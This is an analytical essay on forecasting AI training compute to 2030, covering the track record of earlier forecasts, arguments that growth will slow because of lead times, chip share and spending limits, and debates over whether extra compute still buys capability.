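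The years after that are harder. By the 2024 estimate, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs almost 20 million H100e, more than five times Hyperion's capacity. Several sites could share the work, and Google has already trained a model across more than one data center. But the run would need a much larger share of the world's chips. If installed compute grows by a factor of 2.3 each year, it will be about 64 times as large after five years. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's training, so one run's share of installed capacity would rise from 2.5 percent to about 16 percent. A thousandfold increase would raise it to about 39 percent.

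Both shares are roughly within the range that Epoch AI considered feasible in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 for all its research, training and customers, and even the lower share is slightly more than that. Longer training runs would reduce the share needed, but Epoch AI says runs may stop getting longer around 2027. The trend can therefore hold to 2030 partly by using up room for growth that will not be available afterwards.

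No publicly known training run is larger than Grok 4's. Fourfold annual growth from the end of 2023 would require a run more than six times larger, about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the absence of larger models as a pause in pretraining with two temporary causes: companies ran short of chips and had to wait for new data centers, and researchers found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to resume the trend, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

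### The record of earlier forecasts

The 2024 baseline of four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute has passed one test. Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At those rates, the largest training run would reach 4.5 × 10^26 to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4, released that month, used about 5 × 10^26. The test covers only about a year and a half, but the data behind the forecast did not include Grok 4.

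Epoch AI also applied the same growth rates to GPT-3 and found that they would have predicted GPT-4's compute to within a factor of two. This is weaker evidence, because the data used to estimate the rates included GPT-4. In data from before GPT-3, compute grew 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for frontier models. A forecaster in 2020 who took these rates as the limits would have expected GPT-4 to use between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. For a model released when Grok 4 was, the range would have been 1.2 × 10^26 to 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Both models fell inside their ranges, but the top of the second range is about fifty times the bottom, which is too wide for deciding how large a power station to build.

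The best-known estimate of the period would have led to a much larger error. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. It grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image-recognition system, to AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go. From 1959 to 2012, compute had doubled only about every two years.

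OpenAI did not claim that the faster rate would last, but it warned against confidence that the trend would end soon. The hardware for the largest runs still cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so spending on runs seemed far from any absolute limit. Carey (2018) replied within a few months that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable.

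Carey was right about the rate. Epoch AI later found that growth in frontier compute had slowed around 2018, to about 4.2 times a year. The exact date is uncertain, and the slowdown may have begun before OpenAI published. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 205,000, while growth of 4.2 times a year multiplies it by about 1,300. A planner who relied on the older rate would have overestimated compute more than 150-fold, even though compute was still growing very quickly.

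Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers could grow quickly before 2018 because their experiments were small compared with the computing power already available. Runs above about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to obtain. If this is right, OpenAI was looking at the wrong limit. Developers were still far from the limit set by the world's total hardware budget, but growth slowed as soon as they had used up the computing power that was already available.

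Scaling continued after the slowdown of 2018 to 2021, but people who noticed the slowdown underestimated later growth. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) counted less than one doubling in the largest run over those three years, compared with about ten in the previous three, and concluded that the trend had ended in a severe slowdown. Returning to OpenAI's line would have taken about 100 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Two years later, GPT-4 used about 67 times GPT-3's compute, which was far below OpenAI's line by then but still a large increase.

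*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was also partly right and partly wrong. It argued that the 2018 growth rate could not last long. On that trend, by the end of 2025 a single model would need every graphics processor in every data center for three years. This was a good argument against the rate, but CSET also expected researchers to turn partly away from "more compute" towards better algorithms and more specialized systems. CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* said that demand for the largest models still seemed to be slowing. Instead, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 25-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 4, or roughly fourfold a year.

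Much of the disagreement between the 2018 and 2021 analyses comes from one model. AlphaGo Zero used an extraordinary amount of compute for its time, most of it to simulate the games it trained on. It came at the end of OpenAI's series, which made growth look steeper, and at the start of the 2021 comparison, which made growth look flat. It also affects Epoch AI's estimate of growth after 2018, which falls from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year when AlphaGo Zero and a sister system are included. Grok 4, a very large run followed by a gap, might now be distorting estimates in a similar way. A forecaster who measures growth from Grok 4 alone could again wrongly conclude that the trend has ended, although a true slowdown would look the same at first.

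Even people who extrapolated the longer trend have been too cautious at times. In 2022, Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* combined three scenarios for how long compute could keep doubling every six months before returning to something like Moore's law. The most pessimistic scenario, which received three-quarters of the weight, had the doubling continue for about eight more years. The central projection for the largest run in 2025 was 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. In 2025, Grok 4 used more than three times the top of that range, almost as much as the bottom of the range projected for 2030. Epoch AI had called these figures projections, not predictions, but a utility that planned on them would have built too little capacity.

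Forecasters who wrongly predicted an end to growth had usually identified a real obstacle, such as cost or the supply of chips, but developers responded by spending more, building larger clusters and training for longer. In its 2018 analysis, OpenAI warned against the opposite mistake of assuming that growth will continue at its current speed because no absolute limit is near. Together, these points support planning for continued rapid growth, but with a wide range of rates and frequent revision.

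A plan that depends only on reaching 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 originally had some room for a slowdown, because training compute needed to grow only about threefold a year from Grok 4. But if no lab has completed a larger training run by the end of 2026, compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to achieve the same 400-fold increase in the remaining four years. Whether there is still room for a slowdown therefore depends on training runs whose size the labs have not disclosed.

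## The case that compute growth will slow before 2030

Compute growth could slow before 2030 even if developers can find the power, chips and data for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a 2025 piece for Epoch AI that larger projects take longer to build, so investors have to wait longer to see whether the previous one paid off. Josh You argued in a May 2026 piece for Epoch AI that the leading labs have been increasing their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which they can do for only a few more years. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) argued that spending will have to level off unless AI has become an enormous commercial success by then.

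### Longer lead times

Edelman and Ho expect investors to scale up compute in steps, perhaps tenfold each, and to check the returns on one step before paying for the next. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and it would probably cost at least a thousand times as much. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Building a huge amount of compute at once might make sense if the returns were certain. In one economic model, GATE, the best policy today would even be to invest $25 trillion in AI, but Edelman and Ho doubt that result.

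How much this slows growth depends on how long each step takes. Epoch AI defines lead time as the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it, and estimates it from whatever the lab finds hardest to obtain at each scale.

| Main constraint | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
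| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory (fab) | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Google Cloud customers can reserve chips a few hours or days ahead, but Meta waited six months for 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. A new fab takes about three years to build, and permits and other preparation can add more time. From the first row of the table to the last, investment increases tenfold four times and lead time grows by four to five years. As a rule of thumb, then, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year.

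Edelman and Ho apply this rule to OpenAI. In 2025, they estimated that the company had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 with longer lead times.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two factors of ten, but it is delayed by five years because the delays accumulate. Each 2.2-fold step adds about 0.34 years to the lead time, so if every step has to wait for the one before, the first takes 1.34 years instead of one and the fifth takes 2.7. Over five steps, the extra time adds up to about five years. Growth falls to 1.8 times a year during the first step and to about 1.3 times during the fifth.

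The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether labs wait for one step to be built before ordering the next. If they order earlier, the delays overlap, and the trillion-dollar cluster arrives less than two years late. Recent contracts suggest that labs do order early. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice the company's annualized second-quarter revenue. In August, OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*), more than five times its total capacity at the end of 2025.

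Some large contracts can be ended early. Heffernan reports in *SpaceX* that Google agreed to rent about 110,000 chips from SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, but that either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Still, the labs have committed far more money in advance than a strict step-by-step investor would.

The 2.2-fold growth rate also needs correcting. Edelman and Ho based it on OpenAI's spending on compute, which they put at about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) later gave cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, a 2.4-fold increase, so the rate was about right at the time. But OpenAI then planned to triple its spending in 2026, so growth has sped up when the lead-time model predicts it should slow down. Anthropic's compute bill grew even faster, from $2.33 billion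 in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If spending kept tripling each year, the same model would put the trillion-dollar cluster about three years earlier.

The growth rate of 2.2 times a year is a much poorer guide to computing power, since newer chips do more work per dollar. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. That is a 17-fold increase in two years, whereas the 2.2 rate would have given less than fivefold. These estimates are based on the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed. A separate estimate based on its cloud spending gives slower growth in 2025, about 3.2-fold instead of 4.5-fold, but still well above 2.2-fold.

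Edelman and Ho noted several reasons their analysis could be wrong. Investors might learn to predict returns without waiting for deployment, for example from benchmarks that better reflect economic value. Companies can also shorten lead times by paying more, or by applying for permits before they have the funding. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size would typically take up to two years. A government could shorten lead times further with an "AI Manhattan Project", and automation might one day speed up construction. They also thought lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase instead of eight, although the rest of their analysis uses a full year. At four months, the trillion-dollar cluster would be less than two years late. On the other hand, they may have missed some bottlenecks, such as the time needed to train enough construction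 workers.

Builders have since moved quickly. According to SpaceX's quarterly report, as relayed by Heffernan, the power capacity of its AI chips rose from 0.4 to 1.4 GW in the year to June 2026. Some of that work must have begun earlier, so the increase doesn't show how long the capacity took to build, but it does show that one company can add a gigawatt in a year. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than Epoch AI now estimates.

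None of this tests the last row of the table, because no lab yet has $300 billion worth of compute. The argument for a slowdown is strongest at that scale, since a lab can speed up a data center more easily than a fab. Construction delays may also affect Anthropic more directly in future, because it plans to set up its own data centers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It now mostly rents, so its suppliers have usually started building before it signs a contract.

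### The labs' share of the world's chips

Josh You's argument would hold even if every project finished on time. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Both were growing faster than the world total, so their share was rising. They can keep doing this by taking over chips that other companies use, but once they have taken most of those, they can grow only as fast as the total.

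The calculation needs only a starting share and two growth rates:

share after t years = starting share × (labs' growth / world growth)^t

In the earlier example (You), two labs together start with a fifth of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples, so their share grows by a third annually. It doubles to 40 percent in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. After about five years and seven months, they would need every AI chip in the world.

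The table shows that small changes in the growth rates shift these dates substantially. The 2.6-fold rate is Epoch AI's more recent estimate of growth in world capacity. The last row adds the frontier labs of Google, Meta and SpaceX, raising the starting share to about 38 percent on Epoch AI's central estimates.

| Starting share | Labs' growth per year | World growth per year | Years until 50% | Years until 80% |
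|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4× | 3× | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 15% | 4× | 3× | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 4× | 2.6× | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 3× | 2.6× | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| 38% (five labs) | 4× | 3× | 0.9 | 2.6 |

In You's example, the two labs reach 80 percent of the world's compute only in late 2030. For the slowdown to come earlier, the world's total must grow more slowly than threefold, other labs must expand too, or the practical limit must be well below 80 percent. A lower limit is plausible because cloud customers have reserved much of the world's compute under long contracts, as Epoch AI notes, and Google and Meta together own about a third of it. Meta needs roughly half of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements, a business that brings in over $200 billion a year. If two labs could never hold more than half of the world's compute, they would reach that limit in early 2029, based on the first row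 of the table.

Labs can still get around some of these obstacles by spending more, as Anthropic did when it rented xAI's Colossus 1, but that raises prices for everyone. Chip rental prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026, and You considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

Once the headroom is gone, the labs could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry quadrupled its compute too. The industry would have to triple its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. In You's view, this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects a much slower rise in hyperscaler capex, from $770 billion in 2026 to more than $1 trillion in 2027.

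According to You, his estimates of the labs' compute are more tentative than Epoch AI's standard work, and the details support this. The growth rates are based on only two years of data, and the world total depends on how long chips take to enter service after they are sold. A delay of one quarter gives a total of about 16 million H100e at the end of 2025, while two quarters gives about 12 million. Using Epoch AI's September estimates for the two labs, their share of the total is 18 percent in the first case and 24 percent in the second.

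The figure for Anthropic is particularly uncertain because it relies on a memo in which OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, or the memo may be wrong. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent range of 842,000 to 1.72 million H100e. It also had to guess how many of their parent companies' chips go to Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, and it describes its estimate of Meta's split as "pretty rough".

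These doubts affect the date of the slowdown more than the conclusion that it will come. The labs' compute cannot grow faster than total compute indefinitely, because their share cannot exceed 100 percent. If the growth rates are right, it makes little difference to a planner whether that share started at 15 or 24 percent. It matters much more whether the labs' compute keeps growing fourfold a year or slows to threefold.

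### When spending stops rising

Nesov divides the growth of training compute into growth in spending and growth in compute per dollar. He tracks the systems used to train leading models at two-year intervals, then projects their cost forward at its recent growth rate of 2.35 times a year.

| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 24,000 A100 chips, for GPT-4 | 7.2 × 10^18 | |
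| 2024 | About 100,000 H100 chips | 10^20 | $4 billion to $5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips at OpenAI's Abilene site | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22 billion to $28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projection | | $770 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, the computing power of these systems grew about 3.55-fold a year. Nesov considers a $140 billion system in 2028 "borderline plausible", but doubts that anyone will pay $770 billion for one in 2030 unless AI has become far more capable and profitable. If spending stops rising, computing power can grow only as fast as price-performance, which has improved about 1.4-fold a year.

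Compute takes about five and a half years to grow a thousandfold at 3.55 times a year, and about 20 years at 1.4 times a year. Nesov uses a 2,000-fold increase, which the industry would achieve between 2022 and 2028 and then not repeat until 2050.

The gap is this large because the calculation assumes flat spending for two decades. In the comments on the post, Nesov accepted that the largest AI companies would probably get richer over that time. If spending grew 10 percent a year, compute would grow about 1.55-fold a year and take about 16 years to increase a thousandfold. He moved the date for the second 2,000-fold increase to about 2045.

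The assumption that price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year is also open to question. Epoch AI now estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take about 17 years even with flat spending. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Nesov that more competition would cut Nvidia's large profit margins and reduce the cost of a data center by 30 to 60 percent. Nesov answered that this one-time gain would save at most 2.8 years. But progress could also be slower than 1.4-fold a year, because chip companies fund research from sales. If customers stopped increasing their orders, that funding might stop growing too.

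The level of the ceiling is the hardest part to judge. The analyst's projection mentioned earlier has OpenAI's yearly compute spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031, above Nesov's figure for 2028 and far below the one for 2030. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's spending is mostly rent for all its compute, while Nesov's figures are the cost of building one system. Even so, the contracts signed so far are consistent with his view that spending will level off between his 2028 and 2030 figures. His argument is also explicitly conditional, and the ceiling would be higher if AI earned enough to justify a $770 billion system.

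### Slower growth without a halt

All three arguments imply that compute growth will slow rather than stop, so they give a utility or chip maker no reason to prepare for a halt. If lead times keep lengthening as Edelman and Ho expect, a lab's investment still grows by about a third a year when it is near a trillion dollars, and better chips add to the growth in compute. If labs can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, they can still grow as fast as the world's stock, which has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year. If spending reaches a ceiling, compute can still grow because chips continue to improve.

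A spending ceiling would also take several years to have its full effect on companies that own their chips, because their older chips keep running alongside the new ones. Suppose a company has tripled its chip spending every year while price-performance improved 1.4-fold a year, so that its total computing power grew 4.2-fold a year. If it then holds spending flat, price-performance keeps improving at the same rate and no chips are retired, its total computing power grows 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. Labs that rent benefit less, since they have to keep paying for the old chips.

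Labs can also keep their largest training runs growing quickly for a while by giving them a larger share of total compute. Edelman and Ho expected that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in the labs' overall compute had slowed. Suppose the largest run uses 20 percent of a lab's compute while it lasts, and the lab is willing to raise this to 80 percent. If total compute grows threefold a year, the largest run can grow fivefold a year for about two years and eight months. If total compute grows only 2.2-fold a year, it can do so for about 20 months. Once the share reaches 80 percent, the largest run can grow only as fast as the lab's total compute. This slowdown would be sudden, so a planner who watched only the largest runs would get little warning.

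To do this, the lab has to run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers. OpenAI has recently moved in the opposite direction. According to Epoch AI, research and training took about half of its compute in 2025, a smaller share than in 2024. OpenAI could reverse that shift, but only by giving up some of the revenue it uses to buy more chips.

### What to watch from 2027 to 2029

Slower growth in the largest training runs would fit all three arguments equally well, so planners would need other evidence to identify the cause. Data on spending, delivery times, the labs' share of world compute and chip rental prices should together be enough to identify it.

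| Observation | Lead times | Exhausted headroom | Spending ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs' new commitments | Keep rising | Keep rising | Level off |
| Time from order to use | Lengthens | Changes little | Changes little or shortens |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's share of world compute | Can stop rising at any level | Rises to about half or more, then levels off | Stops rising early |
| Chip rental prices | Stay high | Rise | Fall |

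Chip rental prices would give the quickest sign of a spending ceiling. If labs want more compute than suppliers can deliver, prices should stay high or rise, as they did in early 2026. If labs have run out of money or confidence, suppliers will have to charge less for chips they ordered a year or two earlier.

Delivery times and the labs' share of the world's compute would help to separate the other two explanations. Anthropic has been buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If it had to buy two or three years ahead while its share was still small, lead times would be the more likely cause. In You's example, the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic should reach about 40 percent in mid-2028. If it is still near 20 percent then, headroom cannot explain a slowdown. If it is above 40 percent and the labs' compute is growing only as fast as the world's stock, headroom is probably the cause.

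Slow growth in computing power in 2028 could reflect Nvidia's product schedule rather than a ceiling on spending. Nvidia has announced its Rubin Ultra systems for 2027, but Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, expects data centers to install only a fraction of them by the end of 2028 and most of them in 2029. Labs that depend on Nvidia could therefore add relatively little computing power in 2028 and a great deal the year after. A utility that cut its plans after one weak year might have too little capacity when the new systems arrived. The case for a spending ceiling will be much stronger if orders for Rubin Ultra's successor are also flat in 2029 and rental prices are falling.

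## The case that extra compute now buys less

A planner could forecast compute correctly to 2030 and still overestimate what AI models will do, if each increase in compute improves the models less than before. Some researchers accept that labs may find the chips and the money, but argue that a tenfold increase in compute already brings less progress than it did up to GPT-4. The computer scientist Sara Hooker and Toby Ord have argued this at length, and a panel of experts assembled by a Stanford University project took a similar view in November 2026.

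### Disappointing large models in 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery". *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay published the following month, described a new consensus that model scaling was dead and that progress would come from letting models compute for longer when they answer. The essay called that verdict premature.

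OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, but on hard mathematics and science questions it scored below o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to reason at length. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for the older GPT-4o, and stopped offering them GPT-4.5 within five months.

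GPT-5, released in August 2025, was clearly more capable than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI estimated that it had probably used less training compute. Epoch AI attributed this to RL having become a better use of compute than pretraining. With the new RL methods, a lab could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and still reach the same performance. OpenAI therefore had good reason to apply these methods to a smaller model first. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again once OpenAI had enough chips and experience to apply them to a larger model.

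So the episode doesn't show that larger pretraining runs had stopped working. A lab that discovers a cheaper way to improve its models will use that first, even if the older way still works. Nesov goes further and argues that hardly anyone had tried larger runs. In his account, labs in the years after GPT-4 used better pretraining mainly to make models cheaper to run. The first models since GPT-4 to use a larger pretraining run to gain capability were Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both released in late 2025, with perhaps 8 to 15 times GPT-4's pretraining compute.

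GPT-4.5 had about as much, so on this reading it may have disappointed mainly because it lacked the RL training the later models received. Nesov infers these figures from the computing systems labs had in 2024, because neither company has published its training compute. His account fits the timing, but outsiders can't confirm it.

### Smaller models that beat larger ones

Hooker's case rests on a longer record of open models. In a 2024 essay on regulation, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she had already asked whether bigger is always better. *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) argues that the relation between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. Her best-known examples are small models that outperform much larger predecessors, and Dubach (2026) summarizes them in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Meta's Llama-3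 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of its parameters. Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and found that such reversals had become systematic.

These comparisons use parameter counts, which are a poor measure of training compute. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. The approximation C ≈ 6ND, where N is parameters and D is training tokens, puts Falcon's training compute at about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama's at about 7 × 10^23. Falcon is more than 22 times larger but used only about five times the compute. BLOOM trained on so little text that it used less compute than Llama-3 8B.

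Even so, the example supports Hooker on the main point. The refitted scaling law from Besiroglu and colleagues predicts a loss of 1.93 for a model with Falcon's size and data and 2.02 for one with Llama's, so Falcon should have been better. Llama must have done better because of something the formula leaves out, such as cleaner data or better training methods. Less than a year of such improvements outweighed a fivefold difference in compute. But Meta also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with the newer methods, and it was considerably better than the small one, so the example doesn't show that compute had stopped helping.

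The leaderboard has the same limitation. It ranks open models that many different developers built with older and newer methods, and some developers tuned their models to its tests. It shows how quickly a small model can catch up with last year's large one. Measuring the effect of extra compute would require comparing models of different sizes that share the same methods. Hooker also has a stake in the question, since she led the research lab at Cohere that produced Aya 23 and later co-founded a company that is betting on more efficient systems.

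She was also one of the 12 members of the panel behind the latest report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), so the report is not wholly independent support for her view. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reports that the panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021. But the panel thinks scaling is now running into limits on data and compute, which are pushing developers toward reasoning and more computation when models are used. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more in the next phase.

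Scarce data and expensive compute might lead labs to scale less, which is different from each increase in scale yielding less. The panel's evidence on returns is economic. It found no sign of AI's impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, and concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". That is a serious warning for investors, but models can improve a great deal before businesses learn to profit from them. The panel also described the past five years of progress as unprecedented and did not predict a slowdown.

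### Ord on the newer kinds of scaling

Ord's explanation starts with the scaling law, under which each halving of the loss above the floor takes about 49 times as much compute, so two halvings take about 2,400 times the original amount. Steady progress therefore requires exponential growth in compute. If a lab instead increased the compute for its training runs by the same amount each year, that compute would double in the second year but rise by only a tenth in the eleventh, and the improvements would get smaller.

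In early 2026, Ord estimated that frontier pretraining compute was growing less than threefold a year, down from more than tenfold. He also suspected that each tenfold increase helped less, possibly because labs had already trained on all the books and could add only lower-quality text. Together, he thought, these changes had roughly halved what pretraining contributes to progress. His growth rate is well below Epoch AI's fivefold a year, partly because he looks at the models that companies sell. OpenAI's leading model at the time had only about twice the training compute of the original GPT-4. xAI had scaled the most, but Ord ranked its model about fifth.

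Labs have meanwhile put more of their compute into reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a problem, often writing thousands of tokens of reasoning, and a program checks the result. The model may learn only whether the whole attempt succeeded, which is at most one bit of information, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction after every token. Ord estimated in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that this reduces the information a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

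Chinchilla's figures illustrate where such numbers come from. Its loss of 1.974 nats per token is about 2.8 bits, so 10,000 tokens of text contain about 28,000 bits that the model failed to predict. A 10,000-token RL attempt gives one bit at most. Most of the 28,000 bits are noise that no model could learn to predict, which leaves about 2,300 that a model could learn. Bits also differ in value, since learning that a proof works may help a model far more than learning which synonym a writer chose.

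In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model, on a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in RL training raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. RL would need about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Ord estimated that an improvement the size of a GPT generation would take about 1,000 times more inference or a million times more RL. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the data, which cover only one model and one exam.

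Scaling up RL initially took little extra compute because labs had used so little of it. When RL accounts for 1 percent of training compute, increasing it tenfold adds only 9 percent to the total. Once it accounts for half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord thought in early 2026 that labs had room for about one more tenfold increase before RL compute caught up with pretraining compute. He therefore expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027 onwards, so rapid progress in 2026 doesn't contradict his forecast.

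Ord also argues that much of what RL does is teach models to use longer reasoning well, and that most of the recent gains came from that extra reasoning. A lab pays for training once and can spread the cost over more customers, but it pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. In Ord's example, a subscriber pays about $1 a day. A thousandfold increase in inference per query would raise that to about $1,000, but he thinks most people will pay no more than about $10, which allows only a tenfold increase. The remaining hundredfold increase would have to wait about four years for better chips and methods, which he expects to lower the cost of each token about threefold a year.

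His critics reply that customers will pay more for a model that can complete a longer and more valuable task. This is plausible for a software company but less so for an ordinary subscriber. They also point out that the cost of inference need not recur. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report, separates inference at deployment from inference during training. During training, the developer lets a model reason at length, keeps the good results and trains the next model on them. The next model can then reach some of those answers with less reasoning, and the developer has paid for the improvement only once. Comparisons between publicly released models can't settle how much of the gain survives this process, because their base models, later training and test settings all differ.

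### The index and the hard benchmarks

The frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen faster since April 2024, whereas a collapse in returns after GPT-4 should have slowed it. The score rose from about 142 for o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates the pace since 2024 at 14 to 15 points a year, and the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out at about 16 points a year. Before April 2024, the score grew about half as fast.

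Scores also rose sharply in 2026 on several tests designed to stay difficult for years. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent in September 2026, on a corrected version of the set. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The best score on it was 0.5 percent when it was released in March 2026, and Astra raised that to 62.7 percent.

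Steady improvement should produce such sudden jumps on individual tests. On a steep benchmark such as ARC-AGI, scores rise from 20 to 80 percent as the index gains 13 points, which takes 10 to 11 months at the recent pace. The index is therefore a better guide than any single test to whether progress has sped up or slowed down.

The main finding of the AI Index 2026, an annual report from the same Stanford institute that hosts AI100, is that capability is "accelerating, not plateauing", according to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*. One of its examples is the coding test SWE-bench Verified, where scores rose from 60 to nearly 100 percent in a year, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress*. That example is weak because an OpenAI audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the difficult ones had faulty tests.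 The AI Index also reports that a top model could read analog clocks correctly only half the time. Ord has warned that RL mostly improves skills that labs can check automatically and care enough to train, so benchmark scores may overstate progress elsewhere.

Even the Epoch index shows only that progress continued, not what caused it. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4.5, probably with less training compute, so better methods must have more than made up the difference. ARC-AGI-3 provides a clearer example, because the training compute was identical for both results. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 percent on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's working context.

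Training compute still seems to matter when models use the same amount of inference compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, grouped models by training compute and compared the ten best scores in each group at eight levels of inference compute. The groups with more training compute scored higher at every level. This is evidence against the idea that longer reasoning can simply replace larger training runs. But newer models tend to have both better methods and more training compute, so training compute may not explain the whole difference.

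*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) examines returns through prices, using current and past prices for running benchmarks to track the cost of reaching a given score. On tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, the price of a fixed level of performance fell about five- to tenfold a year. Some of that decline came from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. To isolate the effect of better methods, the researchers looked only at open models, which many companies can offer, and removed the fall in hardware prices. They found that better methods lowered prices about threefold a year.

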